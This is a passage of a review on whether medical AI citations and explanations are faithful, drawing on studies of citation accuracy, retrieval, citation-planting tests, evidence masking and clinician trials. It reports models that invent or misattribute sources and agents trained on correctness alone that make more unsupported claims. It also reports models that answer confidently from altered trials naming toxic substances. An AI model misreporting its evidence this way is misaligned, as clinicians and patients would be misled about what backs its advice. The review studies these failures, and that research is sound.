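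Even a perfect graph could not show that an explanation is faithful, because a valid path may not be the one the model used. One of DeepRare's patients had eyebrows that met in the middle, a small head and delayed development. DeepRare diagnosed Cornelia de Lange syndrome, which causes all three, and cited a similar patient with that syndrome. The patient actually had a disorder of the gene CTCF that looks almost identical, and the reviewers called DeepRare's choice the most astute one possible without a genetic test. Every step from the signs to the syndrome would pass a graph check, whether the host had reasoned from the eyebrows or copied the diagnosis from the similar patient. To tell which it had done, researchers would have to remove the eyebrows from the patient's description in one run and the similar patient from the case bank in another, and see which change altered the ranking.

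## Citations to the medical literature

DeepRare is one of many medical systems that cite journal articles, guidelines or web pages. (Some cite the patient's own record in the same way.) Most find their sources through retrieval-augmented generation:

1. Software cuts a collection of documents into short passages, and a search program picks those that best match the question.
2. The software numbers these passages and puts them in the prompt with the question.
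3. The language model writes an answer and adds the passage numbers to its sentences.

The passages may contain facts that are newer than the model's training data, and a reader can open them. But the model also retains information from its training and can answer from that instead. A citation can therefore fail because the source doesn't exist, because it doesn't support the claim, or because the model didn't use it. Software can often confirm within seconds that a source exists, but checking whether it supports the claim requires reading it, and checking whether the model used it requires experiments on the model.

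### Does the source exist?

Systems that search for their sources now mostly cite real ones. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, gave 150 standard prompts to OpenEvidence, a clinical tool that uses retrieval. They examined all 4,979 citations in its answers, about 33 per prompt, which is far more than a doctor could read between patients. They confirmed no fabricated references and found attribution errors in three abstracts, but they did not test whether the references support the answers.

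Models that cite from memory often invent sources. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, asked five models for web links. When GPT-4 used web search, 99% of its links worked, compared with 41% to 69% for the four models without search. Almost none of the broken links the researchers looked up had an archived page, so most had probably never existed.

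In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer 40 medical questions using several citation styles. In three standard styles, 61% to 83% of the citations matched an article in PubMed, the main index of medical papers. In two others, only 45% to 50% did. Jin and colleagues count every failed match as a fabrication, which may be too harsh, since the matching program might handle some styles worse than others.

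When the models gave only PubMed numbers, every citation matched an article, because PubMed numbers run in sequence and almost any plausible number belongs to one. However, 96% of the articles cited this way by GPT-4o and 86% of those cited by GPT-5 did not support the claim. For one claim about emollients (skin moisturisers), GPT-5 gave the number of an article on imaging in keyhole surgery.

### Does the source support the claim?

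Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, describe SourceCheckup, a program that tests support automatically:

1. A language model writes a question based on a medical web page.
2. The model under test answers the question and lists its sources.
3. A language model splits the answer into separate statements.
4. The software downloads the sources, and a language model checks every statement against every source.

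A statement passes if any source in the answer supports it, even one that the model cited for a different sentence. In the 2024 version, GPT-4 checked the statements and agreed with the majority of three doctors on 88% of 284 statement-source pairs. The doctors agreed with one another 85% of the time on average.

The published test covered seven models and 800 questions. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers contained at least one unsupported statement. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. These models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

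Missing sources may explain more of the unsupported statements than bad sources do. The 2024 version reported almost the same result for GPT-4 with web search, which gave no source in over 20% of its answers, although the prompt asked for them. If those answers were as long as the rest, they contained about two-thirds of the unsupported statements, and only about 13% of statements in the answers with sources lacked support. Support also varied with the type of question. Nearly 80% of GPT-4's answers were fully supported when the question came from a Mayo Clinic page, but only about 30% were when it came from an online forum.

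Med-V1 is a small language model that makes such checks cheaper. It scores a claim against the title and abstract of the cited article, from −2 (strong contradiction) to +2 (strong agreement). Jin and colleagues treat a score of zero or less as a failure. In the standard citation styles, 43% to 56% of GPT-4o's citations to real articles failed, as did 45% to 53% of GPT-5's.

They also ran Med-V1 on 57,000 citations from 6,152 clinical guidelines published between 2015 and 2025. It found support for 54% of them, so about 46% would fail by the standard applied to the language models. Guideline authors are unlikely to misuse almost half of their sources. An abstract leaves out most of what an article reports, so the full text probably supports many of the claims that failed, both in the guidelines and in the models' answers. GPT-5's citations to real articles may therefore be better than its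 failure rate suggests, though that rate excludes citations that matched no article.

Contradictions are more informative than missing support. Med-V1 flagged about 5% of the guideline citations as contradicting their source. Two reviewers examined 100 of these and confirmed 32, which suggests that roughly 1.5% of all the citations contradict their source. One guideline states that exercise before a knee replacement improved patients' physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the trial it cites found no lasting benefit over those 12 weeks. Of the 32 confirmed errors, 17 were about whether a treatment works.

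### Why retrieval can make answers worse

Retrieved passages can also harm an answer. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) traced the evidence from the search to the answer. They used 100 questions from patients and 100 in the style of the US licensing exam, each with a list of facts that a good answer needs, about ten on average. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered every question with and without 16 retrieved passages, and 18 medical experts made 80,482 judgements about the passages, citations and answers. The team has since extended the paper to newer models.

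Only 21.8% of the passages the search returned contained a must-have fact, and for 31% of the questions none did. The models also chose poorly among these passages. Of the retrieved passages they cited, only 41% (GPT-4o) and 43% (Llama) were relevant. Sources that the search had not returned made up 11% of GPT-4o's references and 35% of Llama's. In a sample of these, the researchers could not confirm the existence of 13% of GPT-4o's and 77% of Llama's.

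A passage counts as "relevant" here only if it contains a must-have fact. An irrelevant passage may still support a less important sentence that cites it, so these figures do not mean that most of the citations were wrong. GPT-4o's statements were true almost as often when they cited an irrelevant passage (95.2%) as when they cited a relevant one (97.1%). The difference was larger for Llama (85.3% against 94.0%).

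With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that were fully factual fell from 68% to 62%, a drop of 12 answers out of 200. Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. An answer with even one false statement doesn't count as fully factual, and the share of GPT-4o's individual statements that were factual fell by only 1.6 points. The experts agreed only moderately about which statements were factual, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

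Individual errors show how retrieval can cause harm. GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that used this dose but did not examine its safety. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer.

Retrieval also affected what the models left out. The table gives the share of must-have facts that appeared in the answers.

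| Evidence for the fact | GPT-4o, no retrieval | GPT-4o, retrieval | Llama, no retrieval | Llama, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% | 66.8% | 51.9% | 57.1% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% | 58.8% | 52.0% | 50.7% |
| Not retrieved | 58.1% | 56.4% | 46.7% | 39.4% |

When the search missed a fact, Llama often left out something it would have mentioned if given no passages. This is a risk for patients if the missing fact is a reason not to take a drug. The top two rows are harder to interpret, because a model that includes a fact is more likely to cite a passage for it. The higher score in the top row could therefore partly result from how the researchers grouped the facts.

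Kim and colleagues then tried to fix the process. The model first drafted its reasoning, the search used that draft to look for evidence, and a filter trained on the experts' judgements removed irrelevant passages. They tested this on 2,374 exam-style questions and 1,278 published cases from the medical journal JAMA. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model without retrieval.

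| Model | Exams, ordinary retrieval | Exams, repaired | JAMA cases, ordinary retrieval | JAMA cases, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

The repaired version beat ordinary retrieval for all nine models that Kim and colleagues tested, but for the two strongest, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, it was no better than using no retrieval. They suggest that strong models have already learned most of what these questions cover, so the retrieved passages add little and can still mislead. Retrieval may be more useful for questions about a new guideline or a hospital's own rules, which such tests rarely include.

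Better accuracy did not make the citations reliable either. The experts checked a sample of JAMA cases and found that 36.3% of the passages Llama-3.1-8B cited with the repaired version were still irrelevant. The draft reasoning can also misdirect the search. In one child's case, the draft favoured parvovirus, so the search looked for evidence of that and missed the correct diagnosis, an infection called ehrlichiosis.

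### Did the model use the source?

A model can state a fact from memory and then attach a passage that supports it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) gives the example of a medical system that states a drug interaction it learned in training, then cites a document that happens to confirm it. The citation is correct but unfaithful, because the answer did not come from the document. If the document changes, the answer may stay the same, though a doctor might expect it to change too.

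Wallat and colleagues (2025) devised a planting test for this, which Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated with an added control:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and gives one citation per sentence.
2. The researchers copy four consecutive words from one sentence and add them to the end of a passage that the sentence did not cite.
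3. The model answers again, and the researchers check whether the sentence now cites the altered passage.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still there.

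Khan and Bhuyan used general rather than specifically medical questions and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on web pages. They also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. The agents did about as badly, and one was slightly worse. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven points, so this training did not greatly improve the citations.

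Without the added control, the results from one version of the test could be mistaken for strong evidence of unfaithful citation. In that version, the researchers planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time, but it did so 100% of the time without the planted words, because the researchers had chosen passages that the model cited.

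A moved citation shows that a few matching words can lead the model to cite a document, but not where the original answer came from. The model may have relied on the article about Ledger the first time, and the cartoon summary did contain part of the answer the second time. A citation that stays in place doesn't prove that the model used the source either, since the model may have already known the answer.

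van Dort and Heuss instead looked for the decision to cite inside Llama-3.1-8B. They asked simple factual questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a sentence that contained the answer and once with an unrelated sentence. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how this affected the model's preference for starting a citation over ending the sentence:

score = (preference after copying − preference with unrelated text) / (preference with relevant text − preference with unrelated text)

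A score of 1 means that the copied values fully restored the preference for citing. The citation depended heavily on an early step that marks a name, such as "Uganda", when it appears in both the document and the question. The model's internal state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. When the researchers amplified by 20% the parts of the network that promote citation, over 90% of missing citations appeared, with almost no effect on the answers.

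These results suggest that the model can decide to cite partly by matching names, separately from working out the answer. However, the experiment made name matching an easy strategy because the unrelated sentences were about other subjects. A harder test would use a sentence about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital. Nobody has shown that larger models decide the same way on medical text.

### Rewarding claims that the sources support

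In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) tested training methods on medical questions. Their agent searches guidelines, drug information and PubMed, writes a summary with numbered citations, and then answers. They first trained it on worked examples, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and learns from a score for each.

Rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy by five points but nearly doubled the share of unsupported claims, meaning those with no citation or with citations that did not back them. Chen and colleagues therefore designed a different reward:

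reward = gate × correct + 0.5 × support + 0.2 × search relevance − 0.1 × search use

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A separate checking model estimates the probability that the cited passages imply each claim, and "support" is the average of these scores. If any claim scores 0.7 or lower, support becomes −0.5 and the gate changes from 1 to 0. The last two terms reward relevant searches and discourage unnecessary ones. Without those terms, a right answer whose claims all score 0.9 receives a reward of 1.45, which drops to −0.25 if one claim scores 0.7 or lower.

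One question concerned a 62-year-old man with diabetes and a previous heart attack. Both versions of the agent correctly recommended metformin with empagliflozin. The version rewarded only for correct answers wrote, without a citation, that empagliflozin had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The actual reduction was 14%, and 38% was the reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The version with the new reward looked up the trial, cited it and correctly gave 38% as the reduction in cardiovascular deaths.

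Chen and colleagues also tested use by replacing all the retrieved evidence with evidence for other questions, or by removing it.

| Training | Unsupported claims | Accuracy, normal evidence | Accuracy, replaced evidence | Accuracy, no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 16.5% | 69.6% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| Then rewards for correct answers | 31.8% | 74.6% | 69.4% | 67.8% |
| Then the new reward | 4.7% | 75.1% | 58.5% | 54.6% |

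The agent rewarded only for correct answers did not need most of its evidence, whereas the agent trained with the new reward depended on it. The exact drops in accuracy are uncertain because the figures with normal evidence appear to come from the full question sets and those in the last two columns from a sample of 800, but the contrast between the agents is still large. This comparison is a better test of whether an agent uses its evidence than checking the citations alone. However, it tests the evidence as a whole, so it can't establish that a particular passage led to the sentence that cites it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method enforces grounding and not causal faithfulness.

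The table also shows that, when given evidence for the wrong question, the agent trained to rely on its sources was 11 points less accurate than the one that mostly answered from memory. Its training reward depends on whether a passage implies a claim, but not on whether the passage is true.

### When the evidence is false

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested what models do with false evidence. They took 203 questions that compare treatments, along with the clinical trials that answer them, and changed only the treatment's name throughout. The replacement was a made-up word, a different medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic or illegal substance such as mustard gas or heroin. This produced 809 altered cases, called MedCounterFact.

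The nine models included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a medically trained model. They could answer that the treatment's result was higher, lower, no different or uncertain. Without the trial reports, they often chose "uncertain" for the altered questions. With the reports, they mostly gave the answer that was correct for the original treatment, and none refused to answer. For toxic substances, up to 80% of responses gave no indication that anything was wrong. One model's response said that a "SIM card" in a trial might be a flat, possibly absorbable material.

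Prompts that told the models to be sceptical helped only a little. With these prompts, replacing the treatment raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points for every model. Mo and colleagues also gave two smaller models explicit warnings about implausible evidence, but both still tended to follow it.

This behaviour is partly defensible, because the questions are about what the given studies show, and a model that reports a trial's result accurately has answered the question. Mo and colleagues do not argue that models should always reject such evidence. The models failed by giving confident answers without a warning, which a patient could mistake for advice. The test also used crude substitutions that a doctor would notice at once. An outdated dose or an invented trial of a real drug would be harder to spot.

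An explanation based on such evidence can be both faithful and dangerous. If a model claims that heroin improves a condition because it relied on a false report, and it cites that report, the source exists, supports the claim and produced the answer. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, therefore considers whether a source is adequate for the reader's situation. Adequacy depends on the source's study design, its date and the patients it covers. Respectable sources need this check too, because a model could rely on the guideline about exercise before knee replacement, cite it correctly and still repeat the guideline's mistake about the trial.

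## Cited evidence from patient records

An AI system can also cite the patient's own record, which is easier to check than a journal article because each citation points to a single value in the chart. Palacios, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in Pediatric Diabetes Outcome Prediction from Multimodal Medical Records*, describe Cedar, which predicts how children with diabetes will be doing two years after diagnosis. They tested whether the values it cites are real and whether those values affect its predictions.

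### How Cedar makes a prediction

The records come from Texas Children's Hospital and cover 2,489 young people with type 2 diabetes and 4,018 with type 1. Cedar receives the first 18 months of each record, divided into three six-month visits. The data include laboratory tests, drugs, other diagnoses and social circumstances. For patients with type 1, they also include summaries from glucose monitors.

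Cedar predicts seven outcomes at 24 months. Three are complications: hypertension, dyslipidemia (abnormal blood fats) and microalbuminuria (protein in the urine, an early sign of kidney damage). The other four are treatment goals, such as an HbA1c below 7%. HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over the past few months. Only the complications and the HbA1c goal apply to type 1 diabetes.

Although the paper's title calls the system agentic, Cedar is a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the software calls five times per patient:

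1. The software adds two or three sentences of medical background to the prompt, mostly from clinical guidelines.
2. The model reasons through the record and returns a probability and a table of evidence. Each row gives a feature, the visit, the value, whether it raises or lowers the risk, and how important it is.
3. The software removes rows that don't match the record, and a second call reviews the evidence and may revise the probability.
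4. Three more calls repeat step 2 with some randomness, and the software averages their probabilities.
5. The final score is the average of the results of steps 3 and 4.

Half of the score therefore comes from three runs whose evidence tables the clinician never sees.

The next table compares Cedar's AUC with that of the best of eight conventional models, which include random forests and neural networks.

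| Outcome | Type 2, best conventional | Type 2, Cedar | Type 1, best conventional | Type 1, Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyslipidemia | 0.576 | 0.782 | 0.601 | 0.783 |
| Microalbuminuria | 0.736 | 0.846 | 0.615 | 0.790 |
| Hypertension | 0.732 | 0.778 | 0.688 | 0.666 |
| HbA1c below 7% | 0.811 | 0.838 | 0.797 | 0.785 |
| Independence from insulin | 0.866 | 0.881 | – | – |
| Response to metformin | 0.779 | 0.842 | – | – |
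| Response to a GLP-1 drug | 0.665 | 0.739 | – | – |

Cedar leads in nine of the 11 comparisons, but the confidence intervals overlap in all of them except the two for dyslipidemia. The abstract makes the lead look larger by comparing Cedar's average for type 2 (0.815) with each conventional model's average (0.656 to 0.700). Choosing the best conventional model for each outcome gives an average of about 0.738.

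Single calls to the same language model did about as well as Cedar, averaging 0.806 for type 2, and cost less than a cent per patient, compared with ten cents for Cedar. Palacios and colleagues accept that Cedar's main contribution is the evidence table.

### Matching citations to the chart

A citation passes the first part of the audit if the record contains that feature at that visit and

|cited value − actual value| ≤ max(0.5, 0.05 × |actual value|)

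A citation of a 200 mg/dL glucose reading can be off by 10 mg/dL and still pass. The rule allows proportionally larger errors for tests with small values. An HbA1c of 6.8% could be cited as 7.2%, which is above the treatment goal, and a creatinine result (a kidney test) of 0.5 mg/dL could be cited as 1.0.

Such errors are probably rare, because the model only has to copy numbers from its prompt. Of 70,246 citations, only four failed.

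A citation can match the patient's chart and still mislead if the chart itself is wrong. Palacios and colleagues reviewed 82 of Cedar's predictions for type 2 diabetes and found four that relied on physiologically impossible values, such as levels of C-peptide (a marker of insulin production) that no child could have. Cedar had copied these values correctly from the records.

The risk column is also confusing. Cedar tends to mark a value as increasing risk if it is bad for the child, even when the predicted outcome is good. For example, a high glucose reading may "increase risk" in a table about reaching the HbA1c goal, although it makes reaching the goal less likely.

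### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

To find out whether the cited values affected the prediction, the researchers masked them and ran step 2 again. They adapted two measures from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. In the original definitions, p is the probability the model gives to its first answer:

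comprehensiveness = p(whole input) − p(input without the cited evidence)

sufficiency = p(whole input) − p(cited evidence alone)

If an explanation is faithful, removing the evidence it cites should make the model less confident (high comprehensiveness), and the evidence alone should produce nearly the same answer (low sufficiency). DeYoung and colleagues offer these measures as a starting point and say that the best way to measure faithfulness is still an open question.

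Cedar's versions are different:

comprehensiveness = share of citations whose removal, one at a time, changes the probability by at least 0.10

sufficiency = 1 − |p(whole record) − p(cited values alone)|

High scores are now good on both measures. Palacios and colleagues mask one citation at a time because Cedar cites about 30 values per patient, and deleting all of them would remove most of the input. That is a fair reason, but citing so much of the input also means that Cedar's explanations are not very selective. The features for type 2 allow at most about 97 values over three visits, and many of those are missing. Cedar's versions of the measures also ignore the direction of a change. If masking a value that supposedly supports the prediction makes the model more confident, the original measure turns negative, but Cedar's version counts this as an effect.

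Suppose Cedar gives a girl an 80% chance of managing without insulin and cites four values, all of which match her chart.

| Masked value | New probability | Change | Counts as an effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HbA1c of 6.1% | 0.55 | 0.25 | Yes |
| C-peptide of 3.2 ng/mL | 0.76 | 0.04 | No |
| Creatinine of 0.6 mg/dL | 0.79 | 0.01 | No |
| Age of 13 at diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.00 | No |

All four citations are accurate, but only one has an effect, so Cedar's comprehensiveness is 0.25. If the probability is 0.52 with all four values masked, the original comprehensiveness is 0.28. If the probability is 0.78 with only these four values visible, sufficiency is 0.02 by the original definition and 0.98 by Cedar's. This is an excellent score even though three of the four citations have no effect, because sufficiency does not penalise extra citations as long as the one with an effect is included.

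### What masking changed

The researchers masked citations for up to ten randomly chosen patients per outcome.

| | Type 2 | Type 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Records tested | 70 | 40 |
| Citations tested | 2,050 | 1,046 |
| Sufficiency | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.08 | 0.05 |

Only about two of the 29 citations in a typical type 2 record had an effect, and masking one citation changed the probability by a median of about 0.01. For type 2, masking the most important citation changed the probability by 0.11 on average, and masking the ten most important together changed it by 0.32. Masking ten values at random changed it by 0.065.

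This is good evidence that Cedar's top citations matter more than ordinary values in the record. It is weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion that the prediction depends on many clues rather than any single one, because the top citation alone had a third of the effect of the top ten.

Other results in the paper suggest that the dominant clue is whether the child had met the outcome earlier. The developers withheld the measurement that defines each outcome, such as HbA1c for the HbA1c goal, but the record evidently still showed this earlier status. Cedar cited it in 70 of the 82 reviewed cases and predicted no change in 64 of those 70.

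In a separate experiment, the same language model reached an AUC of 0.79 when given only the outcome's history, including the withheld measurements. It reached 0.67 when given everything except that history. Adding the rest of the record to a complete history improved the AUC by at most 0.018. The prompts were simpler than Cedar's, but the results suggest that much of a 30-row table adds little to accuracy. For many children, a more faithful summary might be that they had the condition at the last visit and will probably still have it.

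Cedar also rates the importance of each citation. Palacios and colleagues plot these ratings against the measured effects but do not report how strongly the two correlate. The large effect of the top citation suggests that the highest ratings are informative. Correlating ratings with effects for each patient, much as Matton and colleagues did for exam questions, would show whether the other ratings are also informative.

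The sufficiency score of 0.95 is less impressive than it looks. The same formula would give about 0.94 to a record with ten random values masked, and would still give 0.68 to one without Cedar's ten most important citations. A better comparison would keep as many random values as Cedar cites and mask the rest.

*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) used a test closer to the original definitions and compared the results with random deletions. Two language models read the plans for 250 clinical trials, predicted whether each trial would finish or stop early, and quoted their evidence. Deleting all the quoted passages changed the predictions only 1.4 and 1.2 times as much as deleting random passages of the same length. For 37% of the trials, one model gave exactly the same probability without its evidence.

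Cedar's ratio was about five, but that figure covers only its ten most important citations. The models in Shen's test also quoted less accurately than Cedar, and 16% to 19% of their quotations did not appear in the trial plans. Cedar's format, which gives every value a label and a visit, may explain much of its nearly perfect matching.

### The threshold, the sample and related measurements

The 0.10 threshold misses small effects that add up. Ten citations that each change the probability by 0.03 could together change it by 0.30, yet comprehensiveness would be zero. The same change in probability can also have different effects on the odds, since an increase from 50% to 60% raises them by half and one from 5% to 15% more than triples them.

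Some threshold is still reasonable, because language models change their risk estimates when given irrelevant information. In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the profiles of 50 invented psychiatric patients. They then added details such as eye colour and whether the patient likes chocolate. The more details they added, the further the predicted risk of hospitalisation tended to move from its starting value, although for Sonnet this depended on the wording of the prompt.

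A change of 0.02 after masking a value may therefore only reflect the slightly different prompt. Even ten random masks changed Cedar's probability by only 0.065 on average, so a threshold of 0.10 for a single value is cautious and probably misses more real effects than it falsely detects. Repeating the prediction with nothing masked would show how much of the change is noise.

Ten patients per outcome is a small sample. If, for one in 20 patients, Cedar's citations had nothing to do with its prediction, a sample of ten would include no such patient 60% of the time. Palacios and colleagues explain that the audit is labour-intensive, but software does the masking. At their estimated price of about two cents per call, testing all 1,600 type 2 records would probably have cost less than $5,000.

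Many of the values are also closely related. HbA1c and glucose both measure blood sugar, and a record may contain each of them three times. The audit seems to mask one value at one visit, so the model can still use the same test from another visit. Low comprehensiveness is therefore hard to interpret, as it is when exam questions contain redundant clues, unless researchers also mask all the blood sugar results from all three visits at once.

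### What the endocrinologists could judge

Two pediatric endocrinologists who co-wrote the paper read Cedar's evidence and reasoning for 63 type 2 cases. Without seeing the probability or the real outcome, they named the prediction that each explanation supported. Their answers matched Cedar's predictions in 92.1% and 88.9% of cases, and they rated the explanations' usefulness at an average of 4.68 and 3.95 out of 5.

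This result shows that Cedar's predictions follow from its explanations, but the endocrinologists could not judge whether the explanations were faithful. They could not spot Cedar's mistakes either. On 29 of its 31 wrong predictions, at least one endocrinologist chose the same wrong answer, and they rated the explanations for its wrong predictions about as useful as the others.

Two clinicians also failed on these cases, but they read only the evidence Cedar had selected. One figure caption wrongly says they read the same record as Cedar. The main text makes the narrower claim that clinicians can't detect the errors from the explanation alone. A doctor with the full chart might do better.

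### Training a network to select the evidence

In Cedar, the language model cites its own evidence. *TEFM* (Hou, Sha and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a separate network, the extractor, to select it. The task is to predict from hospital records whether a patient died during their last admission. Each admission has 458 features, mostly diagnoses, procedures and drugs. An encoder E compresses them into three codes, from which a small language model makes the prediction.

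The extractor gives each feature a weight z between 0 and 1. Training minimises

‖E(x·z) − E(x)‖² + D(prediction from x, prediction from x·z) + 0.1 × Σ z

where x is the record, x·z is the record multiplied by the weights, and D measures how far apart two predictions are. The first term preserves the compressed record. The second preserves the prediction, using a simpler stand-in for the language model. The third pushes the weights towards zero, so that few features remain.

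Hou and colleagues then kept only the features with the highest weights and ran the language model again. They did the same with the top features from several attribution methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a network to divide its output among the inputs. The table gives accuracy on 1,163 patients, about half of whom died. Accuracy was 82.1% with all the features.

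| Method | 5% of features kept | 10% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEFM's extractor | 74.7% | 77.0% | 80.4% | 81.3% |
| SHAP | 70.5% | 74.3% | 80.4% | 81.3% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 69.7% | 72.1% | 76.6% | 79.6% |
| Gradients | 66.6% | 67.3% | 67.1% | 67.2% |
| Attention | 66.1% | 66.4% | 66.6% | 67.9% |
| Random features | 54.9% | 60.4% | 65.0% | 65.3% |

The extractor ties with SHAP when it keeps a fifth or a quarter of the features and does better when it keeps fewer. At 5%, or about 23 features per admission, it gives about 49 more correct answers than SHAP. An extractor trained without the term that preserves the compressed record reached only 71.8% at 5%.

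These scores resemble sufficiency, but they measure whether the new prediction is correct, not whether it matches the original one. The selected features could predict death well even if the model had relied on others. The extractor also reads the whole record before choosing features, so its choice can reveal the answer. For example, if it kept a severe diagnosis whenever the full record pointed to death, the model would probably predict death again, whatever had driven its first prediction. Deleting only the selected features would test whether the model needed them.

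In one case, the model predicted a 96% probability of death, and the selected features included sepsis, respiratory failure and three sedatives and painkillers. Although the features were selected accurately, the accompanying description wrongly lists albuterol, an asthma drug, among the patient's antibiotics. Hou and colleagues note that morphine, fentanyl and lorazepam are typically used together in end-of-life care, so the doctors may have prescribed them because they already expected the patient to die. If the model relied on these drugs, the explanation is faithful, but the prediction would come too late to help anyone decide on treatment.

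## Clinicians who decide with AI explanations

In some experiments, clinicians see a scan or a patient's history, receive advice from an AI system and then make a diagnosis, which the two endocrinologists who read Cedar's explanations did not have to do. These experiments can measure whether an explanation helps clinicians accept right advice and reject wrong advice.

Suppose the AI is right in a share a of cases. Clinicians follow a share r of its right advice, and when its advice is wrong they still reach the right diagnosis in a share s of cases. Then

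clinicians' accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × s

An explanation that only makes clinicians more trusting raises r and lowers s. In this invented example, r rises from 85% to 95% and s falls from 60% to 35%.

| AI's own accuracy | Clinicians without the explanation | Clinicians with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 83% |
| 60% | 75% | 71% |

Clinicians would report more trust in both rows, although the explanation helps in one and does harm in the other. A trust rating doesn't separate trust in right advice from trust in wrong advice. Overall accuracy can also hide a problem, since the clinicians in the top row catch far fewer of the AI's mistakes than before.

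Clinicians can give high ratings to an explanation that no model produced. Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, asked 47 neurosurgeons to rate five displays for software that outlines anatomy during pituitary surgery. A coloured map of the AI's certainty averaged 4.32 out of 5 for showing how accurate the prediction was. But the researchers had drawn the displays in ordinary graphics software with made-up values, so the map contained no information about accuracy. The study asked surgeons what they liked, which is a sensible step before building a display, but it didn't test their decisions.

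Some experiments, such as *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, test decisions only in cases where the advice is correct. They can therefore measure r but not s.

### Radiologists with four kinds of help

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (April 2026), tested advice that was sometimes wrong. They had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 patients each, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, which was already an old model when the experiment took place in late 2025:

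- A single diagnosis with little or no explanation.
- A differential diagnosis, which lists five possible diseases in order of likelihood, with a short comment on each.
- A single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| Group | Radiologists | AI's own accuracy | Gain over the group without AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| Differential diagnosis | 30 | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | −4.0 to 9.0 |
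| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points | 5.3 to 19.2 |

Other figures in the paper allow a rough estimate of each group's accuracy. The AI alone was right in 80% of cases, and radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed at least 90.8% of its correct diagnoses, so they were right at least 73% of the time. They were also right less than 80% of the time, because the AI alone did better than every group. That range implies an accuracy of about 61% to 68% for the 24 radiologists without AI, 66% to 73% for those who saw a single diagnosis, and 63% to 70% for those who saw a differential.

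One patient was a 59-year-old woman with masses in her liver and a mass in an eye that had been blind for years. The step-by-step output correctly diagnosed a melanoma of the eye that had spread. The differential diagnosis put metastatic carcinoma first and left out melanoma. A careful reader could have noticed a flaw even in the correct output, which cited the removal of the eye under the heading "Pathological Confirmation" although the case description gave no pathology result.

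### Did the reasoning expose mistakes?

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The table shows the share of AI diagnoses that radiologists followed. For the differential, it counts only the first disease listed.

| AI's diagnosis and explanation | Single diagnosis | Differential diagnosis | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
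| Right diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

The bottom row does not support the paper's conclusion. Radiologists who read the AI's full step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who got a single diagnosis. The step-by-step group looks better at rejecting mistakes only when compared with the differential-diagnosis group. It differs most clearly from the single-diagnosis group in the second row, where the AI was right but its explanation contained errors. Following the advice was correct in those cases, but doing so suggests that the radiologists either missed the errors or didn't mind them.

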